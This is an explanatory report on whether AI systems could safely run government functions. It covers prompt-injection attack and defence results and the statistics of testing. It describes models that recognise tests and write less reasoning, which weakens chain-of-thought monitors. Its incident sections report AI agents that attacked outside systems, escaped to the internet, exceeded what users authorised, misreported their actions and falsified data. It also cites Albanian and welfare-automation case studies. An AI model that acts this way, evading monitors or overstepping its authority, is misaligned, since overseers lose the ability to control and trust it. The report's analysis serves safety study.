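Gemini 4 Argon appeared to resist every attack until the attacker was as capable as the defender. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate defences that Google puts around its models, so a complete product might do better. The attackers also only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the task, and a model might refuse an obviously harmful one. But someone could manipulate an AI government by getting it to take actions that look harmless, such as accepting a late form.

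### What defences can do

Developers can train a model on known attacks, but using more attacks doesn't reliably make the training work better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which a small model was hijacked on 19 of 40 difficult tasks after training on a larger collection of attacks, but on only 11 after training on a smaller one. The larger collection apparently contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. Training that rewarded variety worked better, although persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of those tasks.

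Filters and other safeguards around the model also help. Anthropic reports that these safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. But a defence that stops an attack can also stop legitimate work. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, yet its success at its real tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. That disruption might be enough for an attacker who wants to delay a rival's licence.

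Stronger protection comes from the design of the system around the model. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system that separates instructions from data. One model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan. A second model reads outside documents but has no tools and can only fill in values, such as a price or a date. Ordinary code then checks each action against fixed rules. CaMeL completed 77% of a set of everyday tasks with a provable guarantee against certain attacks, while an unprotected system completed 84%.

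That is a minor drawback for a payments office. But CaMeL can't verify that a price in a document is correct, and it works best when the plan doesn't depend on the documents' contents. A minister reads reports of a famine to decide what to do, so the reports have to influence the plan.

Limiting permissions runs into a similar problem. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that a model processing information from someone should have no more power than that person has. A system that answers citizens' letters can follow this rule easily, but a sole executive could not, because it would have to read everybody's words and hold all the state's powers. OpenAI likewise tells users to give agents narrow tasks because wide latitude makes manipulation easier, and governing a country is a very broad task.

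Cross-checking works best when the second source is independent. Asking another company's model to read the same document gives limited protection, because Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Comparing a firm's declared income with its bank's records is safer, since the firm would have to falsify both.

A governing system can also delay acts that are hard to reverse. If large payments wait 48 hours, an auditor has time to notice a strange one. A delay does little harm in procurement but may be impossible in a bank run or after a missile warning, so an attacker would have a reason to make ordinary requests look like emergencies.

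### Compared with corrupting an official

Human governments set a low standard for resisting manipulation. In 2016 the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht admitted to paying about $788 million in bribes in 12 countries. Willy Brandt resigned as West German chancellor in 1974 after one of his closest aides turned out to be an East German spy. People also fall for planted information. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

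A machine has no debts, secret affairs or children, so it is hard to bribe or blackmail in the ordinary ways. Investigators can search its logs, and engineers can correct every copy in an evening, far faster than anyone could reform a corrupt customs service. But hiding deceptive text in a tender is much less risky than offering a bribe, which can lead to prison, so an attacker can keep trying. Text that deceives one copy of a model will also probably deceive the copies in every other office, whereas a corrupt inspector affects only his own cases.

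AI models are quickly getting better at resisting manipulation. Kurakin and colleagues tested each Gemini model against attackers that ran on the same model and had 150 tries. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted attack in 17 of the 100 scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82, 3.8 Flash in 73 and Gemini 4 Argon in 87. In this small sample, defence has improved at least as fast as attack. By 2031 an automated licensing office could plausibly be harder to corrupt than a human one, particularly in a country where bribes are common. Banks already accept some fraud as a cost of business, and a licensing office could do the same.

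An AI serving as sole executive can't accept a manipulated order to the army as a routine loss. It would also face foreign intelligence services, which can make far more than 320 attempts to manipulate it. Security concerns already hold back AI agents with much smaller roles in American government agencies, according to a remark by the government's AI standards centre quoted by the America First Policy Institute.

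## Could anyone verify the system before giving it power?

A finance ministry that wanted to hand its budget to an AI system would first need evidence that the system was safe enough. Even with a good specification, the ministry would have to test the system's decisions, prove something about all the decisions it could make, or look inside the model to find out how it reaches them.

### How many tests are enough

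Suppose a system makes a serious error in a fraction p of its decisions, and the errors are independent. The chance that it gets through n test decisions without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A clean record is convincing only if an unsafe system would rarely produce one. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

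For a rate of one in 100,000, that means about 300,000 test decisions, or about 470,000 if one serious error occurs along the way.

A licensing office that handles a million applications a year could collect 300,000 cases in four months, but a country with one national crisis a year would need 300,000 years. The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, and how a system handles a bank run is poor evidence of how it would handle an epidemic. Engineers can simulate as many crises as they like, but the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

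Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone can never justify very high confidence. Their main example is the airliner, which should have a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure give it only about a 50% chance of running another n hours without one. Reaching even those odds for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of test flying, or more than a century with 1,000 aircraft flying constantly.

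Smaller tests have problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing works only if somebody can tell a right result from a wrong one and the future resembles the past. A licensing office can usually meet the first condition because an expert can review the file, but experts may still disagree ten years later about whether a budget was a mistake.

### Why airliners pass

Regulators can certify airliners because they rely on more than testing. Engineers also study the design until they have good reason to believe it has few or no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this makes each hour of testing much stronger evidence. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more without one. A manufacturer can therefore test enough to cover the first year of a small fleet, then use that year's record to justify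 the next.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider this approach infeasible for today's AI. Training produces a model's behaviour from examples, and nobody understands the result well enough to rule out faults.

Repairing errors as they appear may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the engineer Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail about once in a million decisions. One has 100 faults that each appear once in 100 million decisions, and the other has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion decisions, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Repairing those faults makes the first system almost perfect but leaves the second nearly as dangerous as before.

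Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system, with minor failures becoming rarer while serious ones persist. This is a judgement, and measured rates of misbehaviour have since fallen considerably. But common failures would become rarer at first in both kinds of system, so the fall doesn't show which kind language models resemble.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as in real use. AI models can often distinguish the two, so they may behave differently in a test, just as a person may drive more carefully when they know an inspector is watching.

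In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered several questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody had written the request to measure an AI's performance, and the researchers used its answers to give the transcript a score. They then calculated the chance that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

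These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked directly. They don't show how often models consider the possibility unprompted, or whether doing so changes their behaviour. Li and colleagues also had to use public conversations, which may differ from a company's real traffic. Still, they conclude that anyone who cites a recognisable test as evidence of safety has to consider that the model may act differently in use.

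Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model because it too suspected it was being tested.

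One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the final step, with another model simulating the results of its actions. A judge model asked to pick out the original record chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 34 actions by Astra that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

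This is probably the best kind of test available, and Astra's rate of about one in 1,600 is a real improvement. That is still about 60 times higher than one in 100,000, although many of these actions would be minor by a government's standards. A licensing office could replay old applications in the same way, but a treasury could not replay the 2008 crisis, because different decisions would have changed how everyone else behaved.

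### What testing missed and caught in 2026

Two tests of the same model can give very different results. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stuck on a very hard security task would attack systems outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own simulations of difficult security tasks. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

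OpenAI later added a warning to its own results that seeing no failures in a test does not prove a model will respect every limit elsewhere. The institute's results are also open to question, because Astra often noted that its surroundings might be simulated and may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. The attack would worry a government whether or not that was the reason, since an official who sends a false order during what he believes is a drill can still start a war.

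Real incidents have also revealed faults that earlier checks had not prevented. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past behaviour and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. In September, a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, although OpenAI had tightened its safeguards after July. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

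Testing catches some faults before release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI wanted to sell the model, so the tests clearly influenced its decision.

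The new model also showed more deceptive behaviour than the one it was meant to improve on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a conflict between making a model persist with hard tasks and keeping it within its authority. A governing system would need both qualities. Its safety record would also apply to only one version, so a government that installed each new version from its supplier would have to repeat much of the testing every few months.

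### Proofs about neural networks

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Take a single artificial neuron that outputs

max(0, 2a − b)

where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The value of 2a − b must lie between −1 and 2, so the output must lie between 0 and 2. This one line covers infinitely many inputs. Verification programs carry such bounds from one layer of a network to the next. The bounds become looser at each layer, and when they are too loose to prove anything, the program splits the problem into cases, such as whether a particular neuron outputs zero or a positive number.

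In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used case splitting to verify networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that the score for one piece of advice stays within a fixed limit for every distant and much slower aircraft within a stated range. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Two cases per neuron give up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, but their program could rule out most of them without checking each one.

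Later programs have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually by proving that tiny changes to one picture cannot change its label. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Better algorithms may narrow this gap, but size is only part of the difficulty. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers as input, such as distance and speed. Engineers can define bad advice in terms of those numbers, but nobody can define wrecking a currency in terms of a language model's input and output words.

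### Rice's theorem

Some people argue that verifying an AI system is impossible in principle, and cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever orders an illegal payment. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

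The reasoning builds on Turing's halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever order an illegal payment. Somebody could take any harmless calculation and add an instruction to order an illegal payment when it finishes. The checker's answer would then reveal whether the calculation finishes, and Turing showed that no method can determine this for every calculation.

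Rice's theorem does not prevent engineers from verifying a program that they designed to be verified. A checker can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject all the others, including some that are safe. Engineers then only have to write a program that the checker can prove safe. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. The seL4 code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof was about 200,000.

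The theorem is also a poor guide to language models. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of a word, so it always finishes, and a limit on the length of its input leaves a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, somebody could check them all, but a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments and an input of 1,000 fragments give 10^5,000 possibilities. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, which better methods can reduce.

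### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which tries to verify an AI system's proposed actions rather than the system itself. It needs a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The AI system proposes an action along with a proof that the action meets the specification in the world model, or that the risk is below some limit. The verifier then checks the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI system can be opaque. More capable AI could also help write the world model and the proofs, so progress in AI might make verification easier.

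Critics answer that a proof applies only to the symbols in it. Engineers used formal methods to check the software of the Perseverance lander before it reached Mars in 2021, but this ruled out only certain errors in the program and didn't prove that the parachute would open. Manufacturers of driverless cars also use formal methods, but none can prove that its cars won't crash. Social effects are even harder to model because whether a true statement misleads people depends on who reads it and what they already believe. Even perfect equations for society would need accurate data on its present state.

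This criticism applies most strongly to promises to prove that AI will do no harm in the world at large. Some proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably will not make certain sequences, or a chip that provably stops working outside a permitted area. These depend far less on predicting what people will do.

In government, engineers could plausibly prove that a payment system never releases money without a matching line in the budget, or that the governing system cannot change its own permissions. To prove that a budget will not cause a recession, they would need a world model of the whole economy about as accurate as Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem requires. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative and prefer to surround an unreliable AI model with simple, separate guards. They admit that this gives only weak assurance when a guard must enforce a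 general principle, such as avoiding harm, because the guard must then understand the situation too.

Proof could ensure by 2031 that a machine stays within the limits of its authority, but it is very unlikely to show that the machine uses that authority well.

### Looking inside the model

Engineers could trust a test more if they knew why a model behaved well in it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. One of its simplest tools is the linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers use labelled examples to set the weights so that the sum is high when, for instance, the model is reading a test and low when it is reading an ordinary request.

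*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found such a signal in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* later found it in all six models it examined, with scores above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening the signal changed the model's behaviour. Evaluators could eventually make tests more trustworthy by suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested and checking whether it still behaves well.

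A probe finds only what researchers have thought to look for, and they need examples to train it. They have many examples of tests, but none of an AI government preparing to ignore an election. Tracing a model's whole line of reasoning is harder. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours of human work. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but the trace showed that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

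Probes are already useful as alarms. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now uses them as a first layer of monitoring, followed by models that read an agent's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had already studied that incident when it built the system. In the September incident, which was new, the alarm came within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But Mint reports that stopping the training run took about two and a half hours. A planning office could tolerate that delay, but it would probably be too long during a bank run.

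### Reading the model's reasoning

An AI agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, is often the most informative record of its behaviour. An expert told Fortune (2026) that reading these records was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the July attack. If a governing system cut a region's hospital budget, its written reasoning might show whether it had misread a table or was trying to improve its score.

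Checking a model by reading its reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, meaning how well others can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information, and Astra can complete more tasks without writing any reasoning. It could also deliberately underperform without being noticed when testers told it to.

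Astra also has much more control over its written reasoning. In one set of tests, models were told to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as using only lowercase letters. For passages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out what a monitor is looking for.

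OpenAI reports some reassuring evidence. The clearest cases of evasion occurred when testers asked for it, and OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Much of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and most of the gap disappears when its reasoning is longer. Monitors that see only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved overall, although it bases this partly on tests that Astra may have recognised as such.

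Some experts fear the problem will get worse. Fortune reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The experts worry less about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further. OpenAI says it is quite confident the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still looking for the cause.

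Verification may be getting harder as models improve, even though many other engineering obstacles to AI government are shrinking, because a more capable model needs to write down less of its work. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in this written evidence beyond some limit unless it finds another way to show that its models are safe. Probes might provide one, but by late 2026 no inspection method could establish that a frontier model was free of dangerous tendencies.

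### A safety case for a governing system

Since no single method is enough, engineers in other dangerous industries combine methods in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A railway might claim that two trains will never occupy the same stretch of track, and support this with a proof about the signalling software, test results for the brakes and records of how often drivers miss a signal.

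AI companies have only begun to do this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November, and that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI explains that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. A government that gave a model control of its treasury would rely on the model far more heavily.

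The table compares what a safety case would have to contain for a narrow office and for a whole government.

| What the case must establish | Automated licensing office | Sole executive |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions the system makes | One kind of licence under one law | Nearly all of them |
| What could go wrong | A long list from past complaints and appeals | No complete list, since much depends on how others react |
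| How often it makes serious errors | Hundreds of thousands of past applications to test it on | A few dozen past crises, all different |
| That it behaves the same outside tests | Inspectors can mix test applications with real ones | Nobody can stage a convincing war |
| That outsiders cannot manipulate it | Attack tests and known rates of fraud | Foreign intelligence services can keep trying for years |
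| That somebody can stop it in time | Staff take over and some licences are late | Somebody must be ready to govern, perhaps mid-crisis |

The argument itself might also be wrong. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that their safety case is sound, and that if it isn't, the system makes a serious error once in 1,000 decisions. Even if a sound case meant no errors at all, the expected error rate would be

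0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000, which is five times the target of one in 100,000. They would have to be 99% sure to meet the target. A case that depends on five independent claims, each 95% certain, is only 77% certain as a whole.

A licensing office could strengthen its case gradually, as airlines do. It might start with one town and human review of every refusal, then expand if the first year's errors were rare and easy to correct. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this method requires good reasons for confidence at the start, and that the first users bear more of the risk. For a sole executive, ten quiet years would provide almost no evidence about what the system would do in a war, even if they provided plenty about how it handles ordinary budgets.

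## What has happened when governments handed decisions to machines?

Governments have seldom waited for such evidence before giving software a role. Albania appointed its AI minister, Diella, about a year before officials finished describing what it should do in its main job. Other governments had already let much simpler programs decide whether citizens owed money.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his cabinet and gradually take over public tenders, the contests in which firms bid for state contracts. He said this would make tenders "100% free of corruption". Reuters noted at the time that the government had not given details of human oversight or explained how it would stop people from manipulating the system. Diella would not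 handle procurement alone, however, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

Tenders are a reasonable place to try automation, because they have written criteria and leave a record that losing bidders can challenge. But bidders write much of the text that such a system would have to read, which exposes it to prompt injection.

In its first year, Diella mostly continued to help people use the website. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reports an official count of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal up to September 2025. A government video from November 2026, quoted in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, puts the totals at over 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. These figures suggest that many people found the chatbot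 useful, or at least couldn't avoid it, but helping someone get a certificate is not a ministerial decision.

Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*, an article from the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that after a year in office Diella had no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and that the government had never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. The article also summarises an investigation published in September 2026 by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been drafted.

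Without a specification, nobody could have tested whether Diella was fit to award tenders. The case therefore provides no evidence about how well an AI system would do the job.

The plan became more concrete in November 2026, when Rama presented a new procurement model. He said work on the electronic system was ready to begin, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026). Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates for each bid. It would also supervise steps from the technical requirements to the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for particular procurement tasks. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that, contrary to the original idea, "the process will not be closed off on Diella's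 screen" and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand.

This is a retreat from the promise of 2025, but it is better engineering, because a losing bidder who can check every page may find errors that a test missed. The benefit will be hard to measure. By Rama's own figures, procurement procedures without a prior public notice fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before any such system existed, so earlier reforms may deserve some of the credit if tenders become cleaner still.

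### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. According to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, the court concluded that it had no jurisdiction to review the appointment on the grounds the opposition had raised, so it did not find the appointment constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

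In its reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a program with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. On this reading, the first AI minister was a data-processing tool for which the prime minister was responsible, and was never a member of the cabinet.

Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also required public bodies to keep human oversight and be able to suspend an AI system if somebody may have manipulated or compromised its data. To meet the second requirement, the engineers of any successor would need a way to detect manipulation, and the government would need staff who could run a tender without the system. The court added that a technological tool cannot transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials, so a system that awarded contracts by itself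 would probably need a different legal basis.

### The investigation of Diella's builder

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and operates it. Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime (SPAK) are investigating an alleged scheme to rig AKSHI's tenders. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, the prosecutors accuse the agency's former director and her deputy of breaching equal treatment in tenders and of taking part in a structured criminal group. They also accuse two men of intimidating competitors into dropping their appeals. The prosecutors have seized assets worth about €40 million.

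These are allegations, and no court has convicted anybody, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP* (2026), which covers an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and Vanguardia likewise reports no sign that anyone has used Diella itself for wrongdoing. In October the former director was required to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, although Vanguardia had earlier mentioned house arrest.

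The case still matters for the design of an AI procurement system because the prosecutors suspect officials of writing tender criteria that favoured certain companies. A machine that applies such criteria correctly won't make the tender fair. If a tender requires five years' experience with a product that only one firm sells, the machine will choose that firm every time.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did a great deal of harm by following its specification correctly. The program compared what people on benefits had declared with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, it assumed that

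income in each fortnight = annual income / 26

But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, which the program averages to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit is A$500 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$300, the program calculates that she was entitled to only A$150. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$4,550, although she owes nothing.

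Before the scheme, staff looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year. The automated version sent out as many as 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove them wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Some of them probably owed money, but averaging could not show how much.

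The Robodebt pilot began in 2015, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, just before it conceded a test case. It issued refunds in 2020 and agreed to a further settlement of A$475 million in 2025. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme started.

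The tax records were mostly accurate, and the program divided by 26 correctly. The specification itself conflicted with the law, so proving that the code matched it would not have revealed the fault.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed help with childcare costs. This happened partly because the authority read a legal rule as all or nothing, a reading the courts approved until 2019. If a family received €8,000 towards childcare that cost €10,000, but could prove payment of only €9,500, the authority could demand the whole €8,000 back, although a proportionate correction would have been €400.

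From 2013 the authority also used a statistical model to choose which applications its staff should examine. The model gave each application a risk score, which could be higher if the applicant did not have Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to a 2021 Amnesty International investigation, officials who examined high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score.

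The model was only one cause of the scandal. The authority was pursuing parents before it had the model, and officials opened some of the worst cases by hand. The authority used the model to help decide whom to suspect, and the all-or-nothing rule made a small discrepancy ruinous.

A Dutch parliamentary committee called the childcare benefits scandal an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A second inquiry found in 2024 that government, parliament and the courts had all failed. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still working out compensation for many of them.

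### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency went further in removing people from the process. From October 2013, its system MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could find the claimant guilty of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Claimants found guilty had to repay the disputed sum, plus a penalty of four times that amount.

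The agency later reviewed its decisions. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. Both error rates are terrible, but the gap between them doesn't measure the exact effect of human involvement, because the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start.

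The three systems failed in different ways, though poor oversight prolonged the harm in all of them.

| System | Error | People harmed | Time before it stopped | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spread annual income evenly over the year | About 433,000 faced unlawful claims | Over 4 years | Specification, then oversight |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Linked nationality to risk; treated small gaps as total ineligibility | Over 40,000 parents recognised as victims | Over 5 years for the model | Data and specification, then oversight |
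| MiDAS | Treated silence and mismatched records as fraud | About 44,000 false findings | Nearly 2 years | Data, then oversight |

These systems went wrong on ordinary cases in ordinary years, without an attack or an unprecedented crisis, so none of these was mainly a robustness failure.

### Automation that worked

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with far too few Covid-19 tests for everyone who arrived, so it used a reinforcement learning system called Eva to decide whom to test. Travellers filled in a form before the journey, and Eva grouped them by country, region, age and sex. Each day it estimated the infection rate in each group from recent results. It assigned most of the tests to groups with high estimates and kept some for groups with little data, to avoid missing a new outbreak.

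Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who built Eva, reported in 2021 that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on countries' published infection statistics. These are their own estimates, but random testing is a clear standard of comparison. Eva also had advantages that few policies share. Its goal was a single number, results came back within a day or two, and a poor choice usually wasted one swab or missed one case.

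Canada has used automation to sort visitor visa applications since 2018. The program can find that a routine applicant is eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers review doubtful applications, carry out the security checks and make the final decisions. By January 2022 the immigration department had used the system on more than half a million applications. It said it was assessing routine ones 87% faster, but it did not publish a similarly simple figure for errors.

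Keeping a task narrow isn't enough to make it safe, since Robodebt did little more than one division. How a program handles doubtful cases seems to matter more. In Canada, a doubtful case goes to a person before anybody loses anything. In Australia, missing information led to a demand for money, and the recipient had to find the error.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile's Project Cybersyn was meant to help manage a large part of the economy, whereas the systems above each handled one kind of decision. Salvador Allende's government had nationalised many companies, and in 1971 it asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help coordinate them. Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a mainframe compared them with the expected range. If a figure fell outside that range, the software alerted the factory's managers first. The alert went to a higher level only if they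 had not solved the problem within an agreed time.

Cybersyn gave people information and left the decisions to them. Its most useful part was the telex network. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out which roads were open and where supplies were short, and to direct about 200 lorries still running. The software for simulating the economy was never ready for regular use, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn is a poor test of Hayek's argument, because it neither planned the economy by computer nor ran long enough to show whether it could have.

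### AI agents in government by late 2026

Earlier programs applied one rule, but governments have since moved to language models that can read, draft and use tools. The United Arab Emirates, among the most ambitious, announced plans in April 2025 to use AI to draft and review legislation, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Two months later its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. In October 2025, Abu Dhabi added an AI agent to its public services app. Residents can choose to have it renew licences and pay bills, which are mostly transactions they would have made anyway.

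Bulgaria's council of AI systems is also advisory. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board. People hold the other votes, so SKAI cannot make a decision alone.

Some governments give AI a larger part in decisions about individuals. Since January 2026, companies using AI have screened requests for certain treatments in six American states under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Under the rules, only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. This resembles the Canadian arrangement if the clinician has time to judge each case independently.

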